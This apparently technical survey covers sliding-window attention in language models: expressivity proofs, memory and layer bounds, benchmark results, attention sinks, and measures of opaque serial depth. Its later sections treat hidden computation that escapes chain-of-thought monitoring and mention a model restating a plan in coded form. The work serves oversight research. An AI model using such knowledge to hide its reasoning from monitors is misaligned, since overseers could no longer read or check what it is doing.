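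The proof needs only one layer and one head, but it makes assumptions that real models don't meet. It replaces softmax with a function that puts all the weight on the highest score. Its position encoding marks the oldest token in the window, so a longer window needs a different encoding, although the other parameters stay the same. To simulate t steps of a Turing machine that uses s cells, the model writes on the order of t·s tokens.

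The title's claim of Turing completeness depends on letting the window grow with the problem. A model with a fixed window has a fixed workspace, so it remains a finite-state system however much it writes. Earlier proofs let other resources grow. Some have the model store the number 1/i at position i, for example, which takes more bits of precision as the text gets longer. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares these proofs by the depth, width, precision, decoding steps and context they require. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), which offers its own proof, acknowledges that the bounded context of practical models limits such results.

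Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, claim universality for a model with a fixed window, but they change how the model generates text. Normally the window covers the end of the text, and the model adds the next token there. In their procedure, the window starts at the beginning of a long string and moves forward one symbol at a time, while the model adds its output to the end. The string acts as a queue of unlimited length, and the model sees only its front.

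A Turing machine can be rewritten as rules for such a queue, each of which uses just two symbols to determine what to append. Some rules have to append two symbols so that the queue can grow. If every rule appends only one, the system is no more powerful than a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine confined to the space its input takes up. For one universal Turing machine, Schuurmans and colleagues obtained 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. They then wrote a single system prompt that got Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply every rule correctly when it always chose the most likely token.

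Schuurmans and colleagues describe the model as unaided, whereas Schuurmans's earlier proof relied on an external memory and software to interpret the model's output. But software still has to store the growing string and move the window along it. The model supplies the rules and uses the string as its memory. An ordinary windowed model cannot return to earlier text in this way, because its window covers only the most recent text.

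The method is also very slow. In a string of n symbols, moving the simulated machine's position one place to the left takes n − 1 steps, and moving it one place to the right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps, or 980,201 for a string of 100 symbols.

### How many layers a small cache requires

A model that doesn't write out intermediate results must do all its work in one pass through its layers. *How Much Cache Does Reasoning Need?* (Wang, 2026) studies how a limited cache affects the number of layers needed, using a task called pointer chasing. The input is a table that sends each number from 1 to n to another number. The model starts at 1 and follows the table for k hops. If the table sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 5, the answer for three hops is 5.

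In Wang's setting, all tokens in a layer share the same s cached positions, which can differ from layer to layer. The rule that selects them can use only tokens the model has already accessed. Wang proves that the number of layers L must satisfy

L ≥ max(⌈(k − 1)/s⌉, ⌈log₂ n ÷ (H·m·p)⌉)

Here H is the number of heads, m the number of entries in each head's output and p the number of bits per entry. The brackets mean rounding up.

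The first term comes from counting tokens. Each layer adds at most s positions to those that can affect the answer, and the answer depends on k entries of the table. The second term comes from counting bits. A layer can bring at most H·m·p bits to the token that gives the answer. With 32 heads, 128 entries per head and 16 bits per entry, this limit is 65,536 bits, far more than needed to identify any entry in a realistic table, so only the first term matters.

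Example:

For 1,000 hops and a cache of 100 positions, the model needs at least ten layers. Wang also gives a method that solves the task with on the order of 10 × 8 = 80 layers, up to a constant factor. The minimum could lie anywhere between these two figures.

Wang conjectures that the two terms should be multiplied, up to a constant factor. Wang notes that the attempted proof has a gap because it doesn't rule out a cache selection rule that tends to include the next entry in the chain. The conjecture would make a difference only for very narrow or low-precision models, since the second term is 1 for models of ordinary size. Wang also proves that counting arguments of this kind can't give a bound much better than k/s for ordinary-size models.

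Another of Wang's theorems compares ways of choosing which s of n entries to cache. It concerns a particular method that must find the right entry at each of T stages, with a random table. If the choice of cache ignores the table's contents, the chance of success at every stage is at most (s/(n − T))ᵀ + 2T³/n. If the choice can depend on what the model has already read, the best possible chance is s/n. With a million entries, half of them cached, and four stages, the upper bound for the first case is about 6%, and the best possible chance in the second is 50%. Wang counts keeping the most recent tokens as a choice that ignores content.

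A sliding window moves with each token, unlike Wang's cache, but the same counting argument applies. The last token can depend on at most L(W − 1) earlier tokens, so W − 1 takes the place of s. The window is also more restrictive, because every entry the model needs must lie within those L(W − 1) tokens. With W = 128, using an entry 10,000 tokens back takes at least 79 layers, even for a single hop, whereas one global layer can read it directly.

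## What do models lose when attention is windowed?

A model with a window in every layer predicts ordinary text almost as well as one with full attention, but it is much worse at finding a fact that appeared a few windows earlier. Good perplexity can hide this loss, because nearby text is usually enough to predict the next token.

In experiments, windowed models often lose information long before it passes out of their theoretical reach.

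### Models trained with a window in every layer

Afzal and colleagues, who wrote the window as a ring buffer, also compared several designs trained on the same amount of text. All the designs with bounded memory had equal amounts of memory. The smaller models had about 400 million parameters and were trained on 15 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048. The larger ones had about 800 million parameters and were trained on 32 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096.

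On six short tests of language and common sense, the larger windowed model averaged 44.0, compared with 44.5 for a transformer with full attention. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the windowed model had a perplexity of 20.8 and the full-attention transformer 18.6.

The gap was far wider when the model had to extract information from a document. The windowed model scored 14.9 on web pages (the SWDE test), compared with 58.9 for full attention, and 12.2 on longer documents (FDA), compared with 63.6.

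Afzal and colleagues also ran needle-in-a-haystack tests. The tester hides a short fact, such as a passkey, in a long filler text and asks the model for it at the end. The table gives the percentage of passkeys that the smaller models found in the simplest version of the test.

| Model (about 400 million parameters) | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
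| Window in every layer | 29.8 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Mamba-2 (state-space layers) | 99.2 | 95.6 | 52.2 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Raven | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 91.4 |
| Windowed and full-attention layers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 60.4 |

The windowed model's score roughly halves each time the text doubles in length, as it would if the model found the passkey only when it lay within the last 200 to 300 tokens. The score is 29.8% at 1,024 tokens and 6.2% at 4,096, and those percentages of the text are 305 and 254 tokens.

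That distance is probably about one window. The model's cache holds 12.5 million numbers over 24 layers, or about 0.52 million per layer, which is enough for 256 tokens if each key and each value has 1,024 entries. The reach would then be 24 × 255 = 6,120 tokens. Every passkey in the 1K, 2K and 4K texts would have been within reach, but the model still missed most of them.

(The paper gives identical scores for the smaller and larger windowed models at four of these lengths, so one set may be a copying error. A second version of the test shows a similar decline in the smaller model, from 36.2% at 1K to 3.8% at 8K.)

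Raven had the same amount of memory as the windowed model but found 91.4% of the passkeys at 32K. The windowed model therefore failed because it discards entries regardless of what they contain. In the hardest version of the test, however, Raven found only 1.0% at 8K.

The full-attention model in the table, which uses rotary position embeddings, found no passkeys in sequences longer than those it was trained on. A version with an added gate still found 32.2% of the passkeys at 4K. The best comparison is at 1K and 2K, where both full-attention versions found every passkey and the windowed model found fewer than a third.

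### Why the useful reach is so short

Information can travel L(W − 1) tokens through L windowed layers, but only if each layer passes it on. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* summarises an analysis by Guangxuan Xiao, who concluded that the useful range is a small multiple of W, however many layers there are. A blog post, *what i've been reading* (2025), goes through the derivation.

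Xiao assumes that every token gives equal weight to all W tokens in its window. Information then moves forward by 0 to W − 1 tokens in each layer, with equal weight on each distance. The total distance over L layers is the sum of these moves.

Example:

With W = 4 and three layers, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally weighted routes to token 14. Only one starts at token 5, the oldest token within reach, so token 5 accounts for 1.6% of the total influence. Tokens 9 and 10 have 12 routes each.

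With many layers, the influence follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is about 0.29·W·√L. Xiao takes twice this, 0.58·W·√L, as the effective range, which grows much more slowly with depth than the reach does.

This step is open to question because the standard deviation measures the curve's width, not its distance from the current token. The middle of the curve lies L(W − 1)/2 tokens back. For the first version of Mistral 7B, that is 65,520 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6,700. Taken literally, the calculation implies that the model mostly uses text from far back and almost ignores the latest words.

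The residual stream changes the result. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so most of that vector passes through unchanged. Xiao represents this as a weighted average:

new vector = α · old vector + (1 − α) · average over the window

According to the blog post, α is typically between 0.9 and 0.99. To travel d tokens, information has to pass through attention at least d/(W − 1) times, and each passage multiplies its strength by at most 1 − α. The influence of a token therefore falls roughly as (1 − α)^(d/W). It drops to 1% at a distance of

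4.6·W ÷ (−ln(1 − α))

This is 2W for α = 0.9 and about 1.5W for α = 0.95. With Mistral 7B's window, 2W is 8,192 tokens, compared with a reach of 131,040.

Adding layers extends the range because information has more layers in which to move. Xiao concludes that extra layers don't help because L doesn't appear in the formula, but the formula leaves out this effect. In the same simplified model with α = 0.9, information passes through attention 3.2 times on average in 32 layers and moves about half a window each time, or 1.6 windows in all. About 98% of the influence comes from the nearest four windows. With 320 layers, the average distance would be 16 windows, but in a model of ordinary depth the useful range is only a few windows.

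The assumption of equal weights matters more. A trained head can put nearly all its weight on one token, and a chain of such heads could carry a fact a long way without diluting it. Xiao's calculation applies when training has not produced such a chain. The small windowed model in the table above evidently had not learned such a chain for passkeys.

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view from experience at Apple. They write in *RATTENTION* that it is often inadequate to follow the rule of thumb that the window size times the number of layers should cover the text.

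### Windows combined with global layers

Developers usually deal with the short range by keeping some global layers. When Afzal and colleagues combined windowed layers with full-attention layers that had no position encodings, the smaller model found every passkey up to 8K tokens and 98.2% of them at 16K, as the table shows. Its score on web pages rose from 10.0 to 51.0.

Window length matters much less on short tests once a model has global layers. Wang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models with 56 layers, of which one in four was global, on 400 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096. The models used windows of about 2,000, 1,000 and 512 tokens.

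They also tested RAttention, which adds linear attention to each windowed layer. The linear part keeps a fixed-size summary of all tokens that have left the window. The layer normalises the outputs of the two parts separately, then adds them. Both parts use the same queries, keys and values, so the linear part needs no extra projection matrices.

| Test | Full attention | Window 2K | Window 1K | Window 512 | RAttention 1K | RAttention 512 |
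|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine short tests | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 56.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 56.2 | 55.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.2 | 29.5 | 32.9 | 28.0 | 33.1 | 33.7 |

The average score on the nine short tests did not fall as the window shrank. The score on GSM8K, whose prompt contained eight worked examples, did fall, but it was lower with a 2K window than with a 1K window, so part of the variation may be chance.

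Wang and colleagues conclude that RAttention with a 512-token window matches full attention. It nearly does on GSM8K, but on MMLU it scored 1.1 points less than full attention and only 0.1 more than the plain window. In another set of runs with a 32-token window, scores on short tests still changed little. The score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, was 47.44, compared with 47.61 for full attention. They also report better results on long texts in RULER, a collection of needle tests and related tasks.

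A shorter window saves memory at ordinary text lengths. A window of 4,096 tokens saves none on a text of 4,096 tokens, but reducing it to 1,024 saves about 56% of the cache in a model with three local layers for each global one.

### Windows combined with recurrent layers

A model with bounded memory can't use global attention layers, but it can combine windowed layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary. In such a model, a longer window may make long-range memory worse.

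In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025), Cabannes, Beck and colleagues found that larger windows reduced their model's performance on long texts. The model, SWAX, alternates windowed layers with layers from xLSTM, a modern recurrent network. They argue that a model with a long window can solve most training examples with the window alone, so its recurrent layers get little training in retaining information.

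The choice of window length also depends on the measure used. According to Cabannes and colleagues, earlier work by De and colleagues (2024) on similar combinations found that longer windows improved perplexity, but did not examine how window length affected performance on long texts. A designer who relied on perplexity would have chosen the longer window.

Cabannes and colleagues found that very short windows hurt performance even on short tasks that a somewhat longer window could have solved, so they varied the window size at random during training. They also found that short windows worked better in models that alternate windowed and full-attention layers, which fits Xiaomi's result that a window of 128 beat one of 512 on long texts.

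A window can also serve a recurrent layer without acting as memory itself. Song and Chen (2026), in *One Token, Many Lessons*, put windows of just four tokens inside Gated Delta Networks, a type of linear attention. For each token, such a network first lets its state S decay slightly. It then looks up what the state returns for the new key k, compares this with the new value v and writes a correction:

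S′ = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

β sets the size of the correction. These networks normally prepare k and v with a short convolution, which mixes the last four tokens in fixed proportions. Song and Chen replaced the convolution with attention over the same four tokens, so the proportions depend on the content.

They trained models with 18 layers and about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, using two versions of the network, GDN2 and KDA. In the table, lower is better for perplexity and higher is better for the rest.

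| Measure | GDN2 | GDN2 with windows | KDA | KDA with windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Needle tests, average of 14 settings | 35.0 | 40.3 | 38.8 | 43.6 |
| Recall from real documents, average of six tests | 19.4 | 20.2 | 19.9 | 21.6 |

Information could travel only 18 × 3 = 54 tokens through the windows alone, so any fact these models found 1,000 tokens back came through the recurrent state. The windows helped by changing what the network wrote to that state. Neighbouring windows share three of their four tokens, so an important token can shape several successive updates. In the ninth layer of the KDA version, the next update brought the state closer to an earlier association in 65.6% of cases. When Song and Chen removed that earlier token from the later mixtures, the figure fell to 37.8%.

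The gains were uneven. In the simplest needle test, a variant with finer-grained mixing found only 22.6% of passkeys at 4K, while unmodified GDN2 found 56.8%. The new models also trained about 15% more slowly on short sequences. Zhang (2025) had already argued in *Rethinking SWA* that short windows should replace these convolutions, because modern hardware processes text in chunks anyway.

In *GatedFWA*, Liu, Bai and Bouganis (2025) argue that windows can also make training unstable. They treat the window as a memory that adds the newest token and subtracts the one that leaves, and show that the objective implicit in this update has no lower bound. To address this, they add a learned gate that fades older entries. But the memory is still an average over W tokens, so it can't grow without limit if the keys and values stay bounded. Their argument is a reason to test the gate, but it doesn't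 show that ordinary windows fail in training.

### Why dropping the first tokens ruins the output

An operator can also apply a window to a model trained with full attention. The simplest method is to keep only the most recent tokens, but *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that performance plummets as soon as the window no longer includes the first few tokens of the text.

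The cause is the softmax, which makes every head distribute all its attention weight. During training, many heads learn to put the weight they don't need on the first tokens, because every later token can attend to them. These first tokens therefore serve as attention sinks, and their meaning hardly matters. *what i've been reading* recounts that when researchers replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the model still gave them a great deal of weight.

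Example:

If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token, whose value is 0, and the remaining 0.1 to recent tokens, whose values average 5, its output is 0.5. If the operator drops the first token, the softmax scales up the other weights to sum to one, and the output becomes 5. The head's small contribution has grown tenfold, and later layers were never trained on such values.

The problem can affect most of a model's attention heads. The blog post cites work by Barbero and colleagues, who found sinks in 80% of the heads in Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model. They argue that sinks help by stopping heads from mixing the tokens' vectors too much.

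The 2023 paper's solution, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first few tokens in addition to those in the window. Existing models could then process up to 4 million tokens without further training. Training a model with a special sink token at the start of every text improved the results. The learned sinks in gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash don't depend on any token, so they stay in place when the window moves.

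The model can keep writing sensibly for 4 million tokens, but it cannot use text from that far back. A pinned first token absorbs surplus attention weight but contains no information about the text after it.

### Imposing a narrow window on a trained model

In *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) measured what models lose from such a change. They took 11 models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters and changed only the mask. Each token could attend to the first four tokens (the sinks) and the most recent ones, up to a total of 64, 128, 256 or 512. A total of 64 means four sinks and a window of W = 60.

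With attention limited to a total of 64 tokens, the models on average kept 99.0% of their score across six common tests and 93.2% on MMLU. These tests are multiple-choice, and many of the questions are probably not much longer than the window.

(For one model, QwQ-32B, the paper lists exactly the same seven scores with and without the window, which looks like an error. Without that model, the MMLU figure would be 92.5%.)

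The results were very different on longer tasks. The table shows the scores for Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, HumanEval requires it to write a program, and RULER tests retrieval from long texts.

| Test | Full attention | 64 tokens | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six short tests | 72.5 | 71.8 | – | – | – |
| GSM8K | 50.8 | 2.7 | 21.9 | 41.9 | 49.2 |
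| HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| RULER | 98.9 | 2.2 | 11.8 | 18.6 | 24.5 |

With a short window, a model that writes out its reasoning soon loses direct access to the question. With a 512-token window, Llama-3.1-8B nearly matched its full-attention scores on both writing tasks, but other models did not. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 41.7 on GSM8K, against 75.6 with full attention.

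No window in the study came close to restoring retrieval. In BABILong, a model must answer a question about a few simple facts hidden in the text of books. On texts of 4K tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60 with full attention and 15 with attention limited to a total of 256 tokens. Without the book text, the scores were 74 and 55.

The loss is much smaller on LongBench-v2, but this may reflect the test itself. QwQ-32B scored 33.2 with full attention and 34.4 with a total of 512 tokens. If a model does as well without most of the text, the test is a poor measure of what is lost when attention is windowed.

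The needle tests allow a rough check of Xiao's estimate. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with 512 tokens in total. Test 1 hides a passkey in repetitive filler, and the other two are variants of the same task. With full attention, the model scored at least 99.8% on all three tests.

| Text length | Share of the text it can read directly | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5K | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
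| 1K | 50% | 69.0% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| 2K | 25% | 33.6% | 51.0% | 64.8% |
| 4K | 12.5% | 19.0% | 23.0% | 23.0% |

The model found more needles than it could read directly, so some information passed from window to window. Suppose the needles were evenly spread and the model found every one within a certain distance and none beyond it. A score of 64.8% at 2K then corresponds to a distance of about 1,300 tokens. For texts of 1K and longer, the scores in the table correspond to distances of about 700 to 1,300 tokens, or 1.3 to 2.6 windows. With a total of 128, the same calculation gives 1.6 to 6.6 windows.

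These figures are close to Xiao's estimate of about two windows and far below the theoretical reach of more than 16,000 tokens for a 32-layer model with this window. The model had not been trained to pass facts along, so training it with the window might extend the range. The model that Afzal and colleagues trained with windows did no better, but it was far smaller and was trained on far less text.

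### Does a window really beat linear attention?

In *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared windowed models with models that other researchers had converted from full to linear attention, mostly with a little extra training. This comparison is narrower than the title suggests, but it corrects an unfair baseline. Earlier comparisons had used windows without sinks, which fail for the reason given above.

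A 512-token window had the best average score of the bounded-memory methods on both the writing tasks and the long-text tests, for every model compared. But it did not score highest on every individual test. A linear version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.1 on HumanEval, against 39.6 for the window, and also did better on BABILong.

The comparison does not hold memory constant. In the paper's measurements, keeping a total of 64 tokens took less memory than linear attention, but keeping 512 took more. With 64 tokens, the window failed almost completely on GSM8K.

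Models trained from scratch show the opposite result. In the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, which gave all the bounded designs equal memory, Mamba-2 found 99.2% of passkeys at 1K and the windowed model found 29.8%. A model trained with full attention already has keys and values suited to looking up individual tokens. A window preserves that ability over a short distance, whereas linear attention has to replace it. The advantage of windows therefore seems specific to converting a full-attention model with little extra training.

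Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues say they left out further training after the window is imposed, more selective rules for discarding entries, models that keep some full-attention layers, very large models, and tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Oren and colleagues got good results by dropping the entry with the least attention, which suggests that the discarding rule matters. However, those results were for perplexity, the measure least likely to reveal a loss of distant facts.

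### The same weights under two masks

Conversion, like Meng and Li's work on speech models, shows that a window can be a setting. The mask contains no learned numbers, so an operator can run the same weights with full attention or with a window in every layer. (A later section takes up whether such a setting counts as part of a model's architecture.)

Switching a model from full attention to a window is easy because its training already covered every distance inside the window. The opposite change is riskier because a model trained only with short windows has never compared a query with a key 50,000 tokens away. In Afzal and colleagues' tests, even transformers trained with full attention did badly on texts much longer than their training sequences. Those with rotary position embeddings found no passkeys beyond the training length, although the gated versions still found some. Removing the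 window would restore access to the earlier text, but the model might not be able to use it without more training.

The weights alone don't show which mask an operator will apply, but a needle test on the running system gives some evidence. If a model reliably finds a random passkey 100,000 tokens back, it is very unlikely to be relying only on windows of a few hundred tokens. It might have global layers, a recurrent memory such as Raven's, or software that searches the earlier text. A failed test is harder to interpret, because models with full attention can fail too.

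## Does a window let a model reason more without writing it down?

No, a window slightly shortens the longest chain of computation that a model can run without writing anything down. A windowed model has fixed-size memory like a recurrent network, but its layers never feed their output back into themselves, so this chain can't grow with the text. Some components that designers add to windowed models, such as loops and feedback, lengthen the chain, in some cases with every token.

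The length of this chain matters for oversight. If a task takes more steps in a row than a model can run internally, the model has to write some of them in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read them.

### How to measure a hidden chain

Counting layers would be the simplest measure, but it is unclear what counts as a layer. For example, an attention layer takes more sequential steps than a single matrix multiplication.

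Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a measure from complexity theory instead. They treat the model as a circuit of gates with no loops, where each gate takes one or two numbers and produces one. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path.

Example:

A circuit can compute a weighted sum of four numbers with a depth of 3. It multiplies all four by their weights at the same time, adds the results in two pairs, then adds the two sums, and each of these steps is one gate deep. A weighted sum of eight numbers has a depth of 4, and one of 1,024 numbers has a depth of 11.

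Doubling the length of a sum therefore adds only one gate to its depth. Gates that work in parallel add no depth, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time cannot be solved by low-depth circuits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a standard form of planning as an example.

The circuit must also be reasonably small. Otherwise, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input could replace any model at low depth. Even with this limit, finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so published figures are upper bounds that could drop if someone finds a shallower circuit.

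The final step is to mark some points in the circuit as readable, such as the tokens the model writes. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points. A model that writes 1,000 tokens runs through its layers about 1,000 times, but each written token ends one path and starts another.

The key-value cache lets a model carry information forward without writing it down, because each new token can read hidden vectors from earlier tokens directly. Whether the chain of unwritten computation grows with the text depends on which layers can read those vectors.

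Brown-Cohen and colleagues give these bounds for a model with L layers, T tokens and D entries in each token's vector:

- a transformer has a depth of O(L(log T + log D));
- a recurrent network has a depth of O((L + T) log D).

O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". The log D comes from matrix multiplications, which add up D products, and the log T comes from attention, which adds up T values. In the recurrent network, a layer passes its state to the same layer at the next token, so a path can take up to T steps across tokens as well as L steps up through the layers.

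### Why a window removes log T

In a transformer, information moves up a layer whenever it moves to a later token. A path through the cache therefore contains no more layers of computation than a path that stays at a single token.

The cache of a windowed model works the same way, so the T in the recurrent network's bound does not apply to it. The window only shortens the sums, because each head adds up at most W values instead of T. The bound becomes

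O(L(log W + log D))

and no longer depends on the length of the text.

A window also limits how long hidden information can last. If every layer has a window, anything older than the reach can affect the next token only through what the model has written since. A model with full attention can attend to a vector it computed 100,000 tokens earlier. To keep a long-term plan, a windowed model would have to keep restating it in its text, where a monitor could look for it, although the model might restate it in coded form.

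A window also doesn't let the model do more with the same depth. In Wang's pointer-chasing task, described earlier, a smaller cache increased the number of layers needed to follow a chain of references.

### The calculation for Gemma 3 1B

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) calculates the depth of Google's Gemma 3 1B. Of its 26 layers, 22 have a window of 512 tokens and four attend to up to 32,768. The table shows the number of gates on the longest path through each kind of layer.

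| Step | Windowed layer | Global layer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values from 1,152 entries | 10 | 10 |
| Compare queries with keys of 256 entries | 9 | 9 |
| Scale the scores and take the exponential | 2 | 2 |
| Add up the weighted values of all tokens read | 10 | 16 |
| Divide by the sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| Combine the heads' outputs | 10 | 10 |
| Normalise and add to the residual stream | 3 | 3 |
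| Feed-forward part | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 73 | 79 |

The two kinds of layer differ only where the model adds up the weighted values. Adding 512 values takes 9 gates in sequence, and adding 32,768 takes 15. Multiplying each value by its weight takes one more gate in either case.

Converting the final vector into a token adds 32 gates. The total depth is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954. If all 26 layers were global, it would be 26 × 79 + 32 = 2,086, so the windows reduce the depth by about 6%. With a window in every layer, it would be 1,930.

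The number of layers matters far more than the window. Adding two windowed layers to the all-windowed version would raise it to 2,076 gates, almost the all-global figure. Reducing the window from 512 to 128 tokens would remove only two gates per windowed layer.

For a standard transformer with global attention, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth as roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

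where the brackets mean rounding up. With vectors of 4,000 entries, extending the text from one token to a billion would not even double the depth.

A window reduces parallel work much more than it reduces depth. At full context length, a windowed layer in Gemma 3 1B reads 1/64 as many entries per token as a global layer, but is only 8% shallower. If a model's hidden reasoning consisted of weighing many possibilities at once, measuring depth would understate the effect of the window.

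Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the total computation a system can do without passing through readable tokens. This would distinguish a single model from a swarm of models that exchange hidden vectors, even if both had the same depth.

### Why two papers give such different figures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 4,490 for the same model, more than twice the figure above. In their count, a windowed layer adds 169 gates to the depth and a global layer adds 151 + 2·log₂ T, or 181 at full length. The log term is doubled because they count two successive sums over the tokens in each attention layer.

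Most of the difference comes from normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put five normalisation steps on the longest path through every layer. Four of these steps take 17 gates each and the fifth takes 14, for a total of 82. Sheffield and colleagues run most of this work in parallel with other calculations, so that part adds nothing to the depth.

The papers also differ in what one gate can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow a gate to add or multiply two numbers, or to apply a function to one number. Sheffield and colleagues allow any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can multiply two activations by fixed weights and add the results. Gemma's activations have 16 bits, so two of them fit into one 32-bit value. A weighted sum of 1,152 activations then takes 10 gates in sequence instead of 12.

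| Gemma 3 1B at 32,768 tokens | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Window in every layer | 4,442 | 1,930 |
| Actual design, 22 windowed and 4 global layers | 4,490 | 1,954 |
| All layers global | 4,754 | 2,086 |

Only the middle row comes directly from the papers. The other two rows apply the papers' per-layer figures to different layouts. A program by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that calculates the depth automatically gives a third figure, 5,728, because it misses shortcuts that a person would find.

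The absolute number therefore means little, but a window has a small effect under either way of counting. Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting the depth of a model with a secret design as a multiple of a known model's depth, counted the same way.

### What counts as readable?

The result depends even more on which points count as readable. If hidden vectors counted, almost any model would have a low score. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this choice to the user but suggest two possible criteria: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they read at that point, and whether training optimised the output there to resemble human writing.

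Sheffield and colleagues turn the second idea into a rule. They call an output natural-language-rooted if it meets three conditions:

- the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, which includes code and images as well as text;
- developers have not added outputs without a human meaning, such as hidden vectors or invented tokens;
- developers have not modified the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its own activations.

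To prevent loopholes, they also rule out training that sends gradients back through the tokens. They call the resulting score NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

The papers disagree about some cases, such as a technique in which a model passes on a weighted mixture of several possible next tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count the mixture as readable because it consists of ordinary tokens, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such mixtures in its original training. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, every mixed token lengthens the hidden chain.

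Sheffield and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in their measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger version of the DeepSeek-V4 design described earlier, scores much higher than similar models because it runs a repetitive normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run counts as 100 gates, which adds 12,200 to the score in total. But each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't be doing significant reasoning.

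They call this procedure the dominant part of the score, but also report that removing it shortens the deepest path by only 25%. Both statements can be true only if the model has another long path that avoids the procedure. Larger gates would have absorbed the procedure but would have required other changes to the definition.

### Recurrent layers add a moderate amount

State-space layers such as Mamba's update a fixed-size state at every token. The update is linear, hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ, so two consecutive updates can be combined into one, and the layer doesn't need T steps in a row to process T tokens.

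Example:

The first update doubles the state and adds 3. The second triples it and adds 1. Together they turn h into 3(2h + 3) + 1 = 6h + 10. A circuit can compute "multiply by 6 and add 10" before it receives h. It can combine the updates for neighbouring tokens, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. For 32,768 tokens, this takes 15 rounds instead of 32,768 steps.

Sheffield and colleagues therefore count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. Software normally runs a Mamba layer one token at a time, but this doesn't increase its depth, which depends on the function rather than on how the hardware computes it. A classical recurrent network usually applies a nonlinear function at each step, which generally rules out computing it at such low depth.

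DeltaNet layers, a form of linear attention, need more depth than Mamba's. Their update, described in the previous section, multiplies the state by a matrix, so combining two updates requires multiplying two matrices, and each entry of the product is itself a sum. With keys of 128 entries, each round would take about 8 gates of depth, so 15 rounds would take about 120. That is more than a whole windowed layer of Gemma 3 1B, though the 120 is a rough estimate, not a count for any real model.

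Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses such a layer, called Kimi Delta Attention. Sheffield and colleagues find that it has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers. They consider this somewhat concerning for oversight, but probably less so than if Moonshot had reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

Models with the same kind of bounded memory can therefore have very different hidden depths. As the text gets longer, hidden depth stays constant in a purely windowed model, grows with the logarithm of the text's length in a Mamba model, and can grow in proportion to the length in a classical recurrent network.

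### Loops multiply the depth

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. *Huginn*, the model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), has two initial layers, a block of four that it repeats, and two final layers. During training, it ran the block 32 times on average, which gives 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers of computation from eight layers of weights.

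Huginn scored higher with more loops. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test where guessing scores 25, it scored 23.0 with four loops, 32.5 with eight and 38.2 with 32. Without worked examples in the prompt, its score stopped improving after about 8 to 12 loops. With 25 to 50 examples, it kept improving up to about 32 loops, so the model seems to use the extra loops to process more of its context.

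Huginn's low scores with few loops exaggerate the benefit of looping, because it was trained to use many more. The researchers made a fairer comparison by training the same architecture with a single pass through the block. After 180 billion training tokens, the looped model scored 29.2 on ARC-Challenge and the single-pass version 27.0. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the looped model scored 9.0 and the single-pass version 1.8. Both models wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K, so the gain there isn't a measure of hidden reasoning alone.

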